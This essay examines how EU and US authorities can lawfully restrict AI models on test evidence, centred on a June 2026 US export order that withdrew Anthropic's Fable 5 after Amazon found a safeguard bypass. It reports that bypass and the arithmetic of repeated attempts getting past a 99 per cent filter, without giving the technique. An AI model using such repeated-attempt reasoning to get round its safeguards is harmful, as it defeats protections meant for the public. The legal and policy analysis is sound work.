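The product rule that Article 94 applies requires an order to state its "exact grounds" and tell the provider how to challenge them. The general duty to give reasons under EU law also covers fines. The decision should identify the version tested, the claim and the legal condition the claim is meant to satisfy. It should also give the result with its range and account for failed and excluded attempts. An order must explain why a milder measure would not be enough, and a fine requires evidence of intent or negligence.

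The decision does not have to answer every complaint, but it should answer any technical objection that could change the result. Suppose the provider says that the testers left the target file's contents in logs on four of the 40 networks. An adequate answer might read:

> The provider is right about the logs. A reviewer who took no part in the test read all 40 transcripts from the four networks and found that the model could have read the file's contents without breaking in. The Commission has therefore excluded every attempt on those networks, 16 successes and 24 failures. The model succeeded in 104 of the remaining 360 attempts, or 29 per cent. Allowing for similar results on the same network, the 95 per cent range is 21 to 37 per cent. The whole range is still above the 20 per cent threshold stated in the preliminary findings, so the finding stands. The provider received this recalculation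 before the decision and had an opportunity to comment on it.

A judge can check each step in this paragraph, but could not tell from "The Commission has considered the provider's comments and maintains its position" whether anyone had opened the transcripts. The recalculation also shows how much the objection mattered. If only 95 of the remaining attempts had succeeded, the lower end of the range would have been 19 per cent, and the Commission would have had to drop the claim or gather more evidence.

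## Acting urgently before the evidence is complete

Giving a provider a proper hearing takes weeks, and an authority that thinks attackers may already be misusing a model might not want to wait. The US government acted without waiting in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls a day after Amazon told officials about a weakness in the safeguards around one of Anthropic's models. The controls took two models off the market, and the department lifted the last of the controls 18 days later.

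### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking, but with extra safeguards against misuse. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round some of these safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested telling the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that other companies' models were also a concern.

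On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

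Lutnick seems to have intended for the models to go offline. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that they would have to and called him that night, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Two weeks of talks followed, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as daily and intense. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners without a licence. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on the list. So the more dangerous model came back first, but only for users the government knew. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, according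 to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

Anthropic had also added a new filter. It says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but refuses more harmless requests. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect someone who tried that often.

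The conclusions of the government's own testers are less clear. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios said CAISI and the National Security Agency had rejected Anthropic's first changes as not good enough. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one technique. But if CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, the government needed a good explanation of why that one failure justified a worldwide withdrawal. Officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, so the public has only these second-hand accounts.

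### Reasons, evidence and the chance to reply

Bloomberg and Reuters both saw Lutnick's letter of 12 June. Bloomberg's report, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters' report, carried in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, says he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Both reports can be accurate, because the risk he named is the legal condition for this kind of order, and he apparently offered no facts to show that the models met it.

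Officials gave other reasons elsewhere. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner had found a serious bypass and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

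Each of these reasons calls for a different response. A better filter would address the bypass, and screening customers would reduce the risk of foreign military use. But if the government needed time to protect its own networks, nothing Anthropic did to Fable would have been enough. A company that doesn't know which reason counts can't tell what it has to disprove or fix.

The two sides also disagree about the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government gave the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, and said the technique revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's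 reaction was "way out of line" with its contents.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Under Secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The official who spoke to Axios also said the government had run its own tests, but did not say whether it finished them before sending the letter. The date matters because tests finished on the morning of 12 June would support the decision to send the letter, while tests from the following week could only support keeping the order in place.

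The government could have checked Anthropic's main factual claim quickly by giving the same tasks to GPT-5.5 and a few other models. If those models did equally well, removing Fable would have prevented little harm. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos. That may well be true of their full abilities, but the relevant comparison is between those models and what Fable did under the bypass.

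Accounts of Anthropic's chance to reply are easier to reconcile. Officials say they talked to the company for hours and asked it to act, while Anthropic's source says the 1 p.m. call included no details of the threat. Both could be true, since officials could have spent the morning demanding a withdrawal without showing Anthropic what they had found. Accounts also differ on what the government said before the release. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic claims explicit approval, whereas a source close to the company told Axios two days earlier that the government had not objected. Explicit approval would make a reversal three days after the release much harder to justify without new evidence.

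### Whether Commerce had the power

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Secrecy makes sense in those cases because a public rule would give the buyer a chance to stock up. But Commerce had never before used such a letter to restrict access for every foreign national in the world.

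Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal authorities in the letter. One is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, that covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, which makes it a poor fit for an order that also shut out Canadians. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section calls for the government to identify the technology first, through a process that involves several departments and public comment.

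In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process. They also asked for the evidentiary threshold, the technical reports behind the decision and the criteria for lifting it. Kessler later testified that other departments had not reviewed the order and that "is informed" letters did not require such a review. He may be right about letters under the military intelligence rule, but that does not explain how Commerce could also rely on section 4817.

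Even if these provisions apply, using a model may not count as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights or source code. The Harvard essay notes that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay questions this argument because the rules also exclude compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes turn it back into source code.

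In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal framework at least plausible. Some answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop cyberweapons. But the order covered all answers, including recipes and homework, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to separate the controlled answers from the rest. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many of its members thought existing law did not cover it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Commerce probably had the power to stop foreign employees from handling the weights, but its case for cutting off ordinary customers was much weaker.

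A company may have no remedy even when the legal basis for an export control decision is weak. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally lets a company ask a court to set aside an arbitrary decision by a federal agency. But 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's main provisions on rule-making, hearings and judicial review. Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that the Commerce Department exceeded its statutory powers.

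Claims that an agency exceeded its statutory powers are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged Commerce's decision to put it on an export blacklist. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. Commerce could argue that the meaning of "release" is debatable, which may be enough to defeat a claim under this test.

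### The customer who sued

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its developers included Canadians working in Canada, who were foreign nationals under the order. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek an injunction while the case continued. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not win back ground lost to competitors during the suspension.

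*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls. No court ruled on Legion's arguments. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

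A customer's claim to a hearing is weaker than a provider's. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government cut off the home's funding, because the decision affected them only indirectly. Legion could have replied that the order was aimed directly at its Canadian developers. But if providers prefer to negotiate and customers have no right to be heard, an agency can issue a series of short orders without having to defend any of them.

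### The case for speed and secrecy

The government had good reasons to move quickly. Someone who finds a bypass can post it online, and thousands of people can then use it within hours. Fixing the bypass later won't undo any break-ins it allowed. Anthropic itself had decided that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so officials had reason to worry about anyone reaching its abilities through Fable. According to Axios, at least five companies besides Amazon called officials before the order.

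Some secrecy was also sensible. If Lutnick had described the technique in the letter, anyone who obtained a copy could have tried it, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. This justified withholding the technique, but not the legal and factual case for the order. Just Security suggests that Commerce could have published the nature of the threat, the steps needed to remove it and the likelihood that other models had the same problem, none of which would have required disclosing any prompts.

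The order also had drawbacks for security. Nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), partly because defenders use the same abilities as attackers to find flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still testing the models, The Next Web reported. The institute was one of the few independent bodies that could have helped establish how serious the bypass was.

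William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that controls that are too loose can give hostile governments useful technology, while controls that are too strict can drive foreign customers to other countries' products. He also doubts that any technical repair is permanent. If he is right, the government cannot reasonably require a perfect filter before lifting an order and has to say how much risk it will accept.

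Critics also suspected the government's motives. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California called that label unlawful retaliation. However, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, and that the company has asked the court to reconsider. Neither ruling concerned the export order, and officials could be right that a model is dangerous even if they held a grudge against its developer. But the dispute made it more important for the government to apply a stated threshold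 to every company. Transformer, which accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, criticised the order for having no formal test or agreed threshold behind it.

The order may also have influenced companies that received no letter. Semafor reported that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process for sharing new models.

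### When a hearing afterwards is enough

With the APA mostly unavailable, a company in Anthropic's position would have to rely largely on the Constitution, which forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law. The government would first reply that nobody has a constitutional right to trade with foreigners, and older cases support that position. But this order also ended sales to Americans, as Lutnick reportedly wanted.

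*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) is the leading case on how much process the Constitution requires. George Eldridge had lost disability benefits without an oral hearing. To decide whether that was lawful, the Supreme Court considered three factors:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the existing procedure would produce a mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards

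Eldridge lost, but before the payments stopped, the agency's procedures had provided its tentative reasons, a summary of the evidence, access to the file and a chance to reply in writing. A full hearing was available later, with back payment for anyone who won.

Anthropic's interest was large. It lost the use of its two newest models for 18 days while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it could not expect any equivalent of back payment if the government turned out to be wrong.

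The risk of error was high too, because the decision depended on a disputed technical finding and nobody had published a threshold. Officials could have reduced that risk, perhaps within a day, by telling Anthropic which report they were relying on, hearing its objections and running the comparison with other models.

If the danger was real, the government had the strongest possible interest in stopping cyberattacks. Its interest in withholding the evidence from Anthropic was much weaker, since Amazon had already told the company about the technique. If the government also had classified evidence, it could have given Anthropic an unclassified summary.

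*Mathews* does not say how soon a later hearing must take place, but two other Supreme Court cases help. *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) concerned pupils suspended for up to ten days. The Court required schools to give a pupil notice of the accusation and, if the pupil denied it, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. A school could remove a dangerous pupil immediately but had to provide the notice and hearing as soon as practicable. A company whose main product the government has withdrawn can fairly expect at least the same protections.

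In an even closer case, *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials suspended racehorse trainer John Barchi for 15 days after a laboratory found a drug in a horse he trained. The Supreme Court accepted a suspension before a full hearing because the test gave officials good reason to suspect him. But it held that the state's procedure violated due process because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing and decision, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before learning whether it was justified.

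Anthropic's 18 days had the same problem. The company met often with officials, and those meetings may have helped it repair the model more than a formal hearing would have. But no neutral person had to decide whether the original order was justified, and the government had no deadline for giving its reasons. The government's best argument also comes from *Barchi*, and it is that a reliable test can justify acting first. But the government would have to show that it already had such a test when it sent the letter.

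A numerical example shows how much the timing of the hearing matters. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model does 80 units of harm each day it is on the market, and keeping a safe model off the market does 10 units of harm a day to its provider and users. A hearing takes three days and always reaches the right answer.

| Procedure | Expected harm |
|---|---|
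| Hear the provider, then decide | 0.3 × 80 × 3 = 72 |
| Order first, finish the hearing on day 3 | 0.7 × 10 × 3 = 21 |
| Order first, finish the hearing on day 18 | 0.7 × 10 × 18 = 126 |

Acting first is the best choice if the hearing follows immediately and the worst if it takes 18 days. At about ten days, acting first and waiting are equally good. If a dangerous model did ten times as much harm, acting first would be better even with an 18-day delay, but a prompt hearing would still reduce the expected harm from 126 units to 21. Real hearings sometimes get the answer wrong, and nobody knows the true daily figures. Still, an emergency is a poor excuse for delaying the hearing once the model is off the market, because the public is already protected and the provider's losses grow every day.

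### The Commission's interim measures

Article 5(3) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and there must be a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act.

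The Commission would have had trouble meeting that last condition in the Fable case. A bypass, like a dangerous test score, is not in itself a breach of the Act. Anthropic says its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release. One narrow bypass after that much testing is weak evidence of an infringement, though a refusal to repair a serious bypass would be stronger evidence.

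Industry critics argue that Article 5(3) exceeds the AI Act. The Act authorises the Commission to set "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fine proceedings, but it does not mention interim measures against providers of general-purpose models. Taking a product off the market is more than a procedural detail, and EU law reserves the essential elements of a subject for legislation. The Regulation's preamble does not explain where the power comes from either, mentioning only that the Commission may investigate and "request measures" before opening proceedings.

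The Commission can cite *Camera Care* (1980) as precedent. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures even though the competition rules at the time did not mention them, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to be effective. The Commission can also argue that Article 93 of the AI Act already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, so an interim measure only lets it use an existing power sooner. These are decent arguments, but it is a stretch to infer a power over an entire product from rules about how to impose fines.

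The precautionary principle, which the court applied in *Pfizer*, is another defence. But it concerns uncertainty about risk, so it can't replace evidence that a provider has broken the law. Precautionary measures are also supposed to be provisional, and authorities must review them as they learn more.

Article 5(3) does not say how long a measure may last. Under a very similar rule for online platforms in the Digital Services Act, interim measures apply for a specified period, and the Commission can renew them if necessary. The missing time limit may matter little in court, since *Camera Care* allowed only temporary measures that went no further than the situation required and respected the company's right to be heard. An official should still write an end date into the order, because a provider could otherwise argue that the measure was a permanent withdrawal based on provisional evidence.

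The Implementing Regulation doesn't guarantee a hearing on an interim measure, because the rights in Articles 7 and 8 begin only with preliminary findings. But under the product rule that Article 94 of the AI Act incorporates, an authority that cannot wait for a prior hearing must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision. Article 5(3) describes urgency in almost the same words as that rule, so it would be strange if the Commission could rely on urgency without owing the company the same later hearing and review.

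As with a broken commitment, the Commission might not be able to fine a provider simply for ignoring an interim measure, because an order under Article 5(3) may not count as a request under Article 93. The Commission would be safer if it also made an Article 93 request as soon as it had enough evidence, or based the fine on the underlying infringement.

### An emergency power for the United States

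The June order led people on both sides to ask Congress for a proper procedure. Rozenshtein wants legislation with meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Existing emergency powers show some of the options for such a procedure.

| Power | What justifies it | Who decides | How long it lasts | When the company gets a hearing |
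|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce letter of June 2026 | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Commerce Department | "Until further notice" | No guaranteed hearing |
| EU interim measure | Urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement | European Commission | No stated limit | Beforehand or, in urgent cases, as soon as possible afterwards |
| Compulsory US food recall | Reasonable probability that unsafe food will cause serious harm or death | Food and Drug Administration | Until the agency ends it | Within two days of the order |
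| US court's temporary restraining order without notice | Immediate and irreparable injury | Federal judge | 14 days, normally renewable once | Before the judge issues a longer order |

The export regulations allow some appeals to the Under Secretary, who may grant an informal hearing but doesn't have to. In this case the Under Secretary would have been Kessler, reviewing a letter signed by a superior.

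The FRONTIER bill has a similar weakness, since the Secretary of Commerce would choose the hearing officer for the Secretary's own emergency orders. In the June case, Lutnick would have chosen who reviewed his own decision. This arrangement is fast and would at least give the developer a formal chance to respond. Congress could keep the speed and add independence by requiring a judge to approve any order that lasted longer than a few days.

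Under Anthropic's draft bill, a federal judge would decide whether to issue the order, and the Commerce Department would have to show that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Had that standard applied in June, the government would clearly have lost if the court accepted Anthropic's account of the bypass. Even if the court accepted Sacks's account, in which the bypass made a cyberweapon usable, the government would have had to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

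That is a high threshold for a temporary order. Rozenshtein notes that shortly before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued for a power to block models that a third-party assessment found to present "unacceptable risks". The October draft would require much more. A company whose models were just taken off the market has an obvious interest in making that harder to do again, though it also knows first-hand what can go wrong.

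Requiring a judge's approval need not slow the process, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. They can do so without hearing the other side if the applicant swears to specific facts and explains why there was no time for notice. Congress could therefore set a lower standard for the first few days and a higher one for anything longer. Lutnick might have obtained a short order on 12 June with a sworn statement from CAISI about what it had tested. To keep Fable off the market until 30 June, the government would have had to return to court with the comparison between models, where Anthropic could have challenged it.

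## Defending the decision in court

A provider that loses before the authority can ask a court to undo the decision. The judges examine what the authority knew, how it treated the provider and whether its reasons support the decision, but they do not rerun the test. EU and US courts review such decisions differently, so the same 12 successes in 40 attempts might be enough to support an order in a US court but not in an EU court.

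### Bringing a case in Luxembourg

A provider can challenge a European Commission decision in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. It must do so within two months of being notified of the decision, plus ten days that the court's rules allow for distance. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law in some other way or misused its powers. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law, so the General Court's reading of the transcripts is usually final.

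Suing does not suspend the decision. To have a withdrawal order suspended, a provider would have to convince the court's president that its case is arguable, that it will suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. Money can make up for lost sales later, so they rarely count as irreparable harm unless they threaten the company's survival. A judgment can take several years, by which time the model will be obsolete, so the ruling on suspension may matter more to the provider than the judgment.

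The provider can't challenge every step that leads to the final decision. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice refused to hear a case against a statement of objections, the competition-law equivalent of preliminary findings, because the statement did not yet change IBM's legal position. The same reasoning probably protects the "simple" information requests of August 2026 from challenge. A decision demanding access to a model binds the provider, so the provider can challenge it. The provider can probably challenge an Article 93 request too, since ignoring it can lead to a fine. It should do so within the two-month limit, because the judges may refuse to reconsider the request when they review the fine.

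Customers will find it much harder to sue. Unless a decision is addressed to them, they generally have to show that it affects them directly and individually. In *Plaumann* (1963), an importer of clementines failed this test because anyone could import clementines. A business that built its product on a withdrawn model has the same problem, since anyone could have bought access to the model.

The EU's courts can uphold or annul an order, but they can't replace it with a different one, such as an order to add a filter instead of withdrawing the model. They have more power over fines. Article 101 of the AI Act gives them unlimited jurisdiction, so they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine according to their own view of what it should be.

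The provider can also bring better evidence to court than it could produce in the 21-day reply period. In *Knauf Gips* (2010), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that a company may dispute facts in court even if it did not dispute them before the Commission. Two months is long enough to build 40 new mock networks and run the larger test described earlier. The Commission, however, can't defend its decision with reasons it did not give at the time.

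If the provider wins, the decision is void and the Commission must correct whatever the court found wrong. The Commission may be able to start again, since its Implementing Regulation stops the limitation period for a fine from running while the case is in court. To get compensation, a provider must prove a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, and few companies succeed. UPS got the decision against its merger annulled, then claimed about €1.7 billion in damages and lost in the General Court in 2022.

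### How closely EU judges examine technical evidence

*Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991) began when the university imported an electron microscope from Japan and customs officials wanted DM 31,110 in duty. Scientific instruments were exempt unless a European manufacturer made an equivalent. The European Commission decided, on the advice of a group of experts, that a Philips microscope was equivalent. Germany's highest tax court doubted that judges who know little about a technology should simply trust the Commission's experts, and it referred the case to the European Court of Justice.

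The European Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needs discretion to make complex technical evaluations, but held that this discretion makes procedural rights even more important. The Commission must examine all relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, let the person concerned respond, and give adequate reasons.

The Commission had failed on all three points. Nothing showed that its experts knew enough about the university's fields of research, such as chemistry and biology, or had consulted anyone who did. The university knew best what it needed the microscope for, but had no chance to comment on the experts' information. The Commission had also copied its reasons from an earlier decision. The court declared the decision invalid without deciding whether the two microscopes were equivalent.

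A decision about an AI model could fail in the same way even if the test was sound. For example, a team of hacking specialists might grade a biology test without consulting a biologist, or an official might paste the same paragraph about systemic risk into decisions on two different models.

*Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) deals with the evidence in more detail. The Commission had blocked Tetra Laval, which dominated the market for drinks cartons, from buying Sidel, a maker of machines for plastic bottles. It predicted that Tetra would use its strength in cartons to dominate the bottle business too. The General Court annulled the decision, and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had exceeded their role.

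The Court of Justice disagreed. Judges must respect the Commission's discretion in economic matters, but they must also check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and that it can support the Commission's conclusions.

Each of these requirements applies to the 12 successes. The evidence is inaccurate if the evaluator tested the wrong version of the model, and unreliable if a second grader counts only nine successes. If another of the Commission's experts ran the same test and got six, the evidence is inconsistent until someone explains the difference. It is incomplete without the 28 failures and the scores of older models. Even if the evidence meets these four requirements, a break-in on a mock network may not support a conclusion about hospitals.

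Tetra had also promised not to exploit its position in cartons, and the Commission had refused on principle to consider promises about future conduct. Both courts said the Commission should have considered them. A Commission official who refuses to discuss a filter before ordering a withdrawal would make a similar mistake.

In the Intel litigation, a large fine depended on a flawed test. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, mainly for giving rebates to computer makers and a retailer on condition that they bought all or nearly all of their processors from Intel. It also objected to payments for delaying or cancelling products that used a rival's chips. The Commission argued that it did not have to prove the effects of such rebates to show that they were unlawful. But it also tested whether a competitor as efficient as Intel would have had to sell at a loss to make up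 for the rebates customers would lose by switching.

The General Court upheld the fine in 2014 without properly examining that calculation. In 2017 the Court of Justice sent the case back because the calculation had played an important part in the Commission's decision. The General Court then found errors in the calculation. For NEC, one of the computer makers, the Commission had applied one quarter's result to the whole period of about three years. In 2022 the General Court gave Intel the benefit of the doubt and annulled the findings on rebates. It also annulled the whole fine, because it could not tell how much of the fine was for the payments. The Court of Justice confirmed the result in 2024, fifteen years after the fine.

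An authority therefore can't call a test optional and expect judges to overlook its errors. Testing a model in March and fining the provider for every version it sold until December would be like applying one quarter's result to three years.

The Commission later fined Intel €376 million for the payments alone. In December 2025 the General Court agreed that the payments were unlawful but used its unlimited jurisdiction to reduce the fine to about €237 million.

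### Whether an American agency acted reasonably

No federal statute yet gives an agency a general power to restrict AI models because of a test result, so how a decision is challenged in court depends on the law the agency uses. By default, challengers sue in federal district court, usually within six years. Many statutes instead require them to go directly to an appeals court, with a much shorter deadline. Customers are more likely to get a hearing than in the EU courts in Luxembourg, because people injured by a decision can often sue if the statute protects interests like theirs. Congress can also block the ordinary route to court, as it did for export controls.

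Courts usually ask whether the decision was arbitrary and capricious. The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), continued the dispute that produced the *Chrysler* ruling on crash-test dummies. The road safety agency had revoked a later version of its restraint rule because it doubted that automatic seat belts would save many lives. The Supreme Court held that the revocation was arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags instead.

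Under *State Farm*, an agency acts arbitrarily if it

- relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider
- entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem
- gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence
- reaches a conclusion so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor expertise can explain it.

Courts apply the substantial-evidence standard when a statute calls for it or when the agency has held a formal, trial-like hearing. In *ADPSO v. Board of Governors* (1984), Antonin Scalia, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, concluded that this standard and the arbitrary-or-capricious standard require the same amount of factual support. They differ mainly in which documents the court may consider. Under either standard, a court may uphold the decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time (*SEC v. Chenery*, 1943), so the agency can't defend it with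 tests run afterward.

Judges defer most to agencies on difficult science. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would not significantly harm the environment. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, though nobody could be certain of it, because the agency had considered and disclosed the uncertainty. The Court wrote that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential".

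The Court contrasted such predictions with "simple findings of fact", and an AI evaluation contains both. A judge can read the transcript as well as anyone to check the simple fact of whether a model fetched the marked file in attempt 17. But an agency that concludes from 12 such successes that criminals will attack real companies is making a prediction, and it can expect more deference there if it admits what it doesn't know.

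Courts no longer give agencies that deference on what a statute means. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now interpret the statute themselves, although they may find the agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still leave some choices to the agency. A court would therefore decide for itself whether using an AI model over the internet is an "export", but would defer much more to the agency on how easily attackers could get past the model's filter.

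### The ban that depended on 240 rats

Judicial deference on science has limits, as *Gulf South Insulation v. CPSC* (1983) shows. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had banned a foam insulation from homes and schools because it gave off formaldehyde. The statute required substantial evidence of an unreasonable risk. For cancer, the agency relied on an experiment in which 240 rats breathed a high concentration of formaldehyde and 103 developed nasal tumours. It put this result into a statistical model and estimated a risk of up to 51 cancers per million people.

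The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban. It said that relying on a single experiment with so few animals was not good science, and that 20 more or 20 fewer tumours would have changed the estimate drastically. It also criticised the measurements of formaldehyde in houses, because many came from homes whose residents had complained. The agency had therefore not shown how much formaldehyde people in typical homes would breathe.

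The criticism of the house measurements is stronger than the one about the rats. If the true tumour rate was 43 per cent, another group of 240 rats would differ by 20 or more tumours only about 1 per cent of the time. The experiment was good evidence about rats at that dose. The uncertain step was extrapolating from a high dose in rats to a low dose in people, and testing a thousand more rats at the same dose would not have made that step much more certain. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen in 2004, so the regulator may have been right about the hazard even though it had not proved how large the risk was in people's homes.

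A test of forty hacking attempts is a much smaller experiment than a study of 240 rats, and an agency that relied on it could face both of the Fifth Circuit's objections. More attempts would address the objection about size, but the agency could address the objection about the people at risk only with better evidence about real networks.

Other courts might be more lenient. The Supreme Court decided *Baltimore Gas* two months after *Gulf South*, and an agency that openly discussed the gap between its experiment and the real world would now have a stronger argument for deference.

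### When a jury or *Daubert* comes into it

An agency that wants to punish a company may have to prove its case to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had used an in-house judge to impose a $300,000 penalty on George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, for fraud. The Supreme Court held that Jarkesy had a constitutional right to a jury trial because the penalty was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled an old common-law claim.

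*Jarkesy* does not cover every penalty, because the Court left in place *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed a federal agency to fine employers without a jury for breaking new workplace safety rules. Penalising an AI company for lying about its tests looks more like *Jarkesy*, while a penalty for using an outdated test method looks more like *Atlas Roofing*. In 2025 appeals courts split over whether the Federal Communications Commission could fine telephone companies without first giving them a jury trial, and the Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the dispute.

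In a federal trial, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) also requires the judge to keep unreliable expert evidence from the jury. The judge considers whether anyone can test the expert's method and has done so, whether other specialists have reviewed it, its error rate, whether written standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this duty to experts who rely on skill and experience, which would include a red teamer who probes a model by hand.

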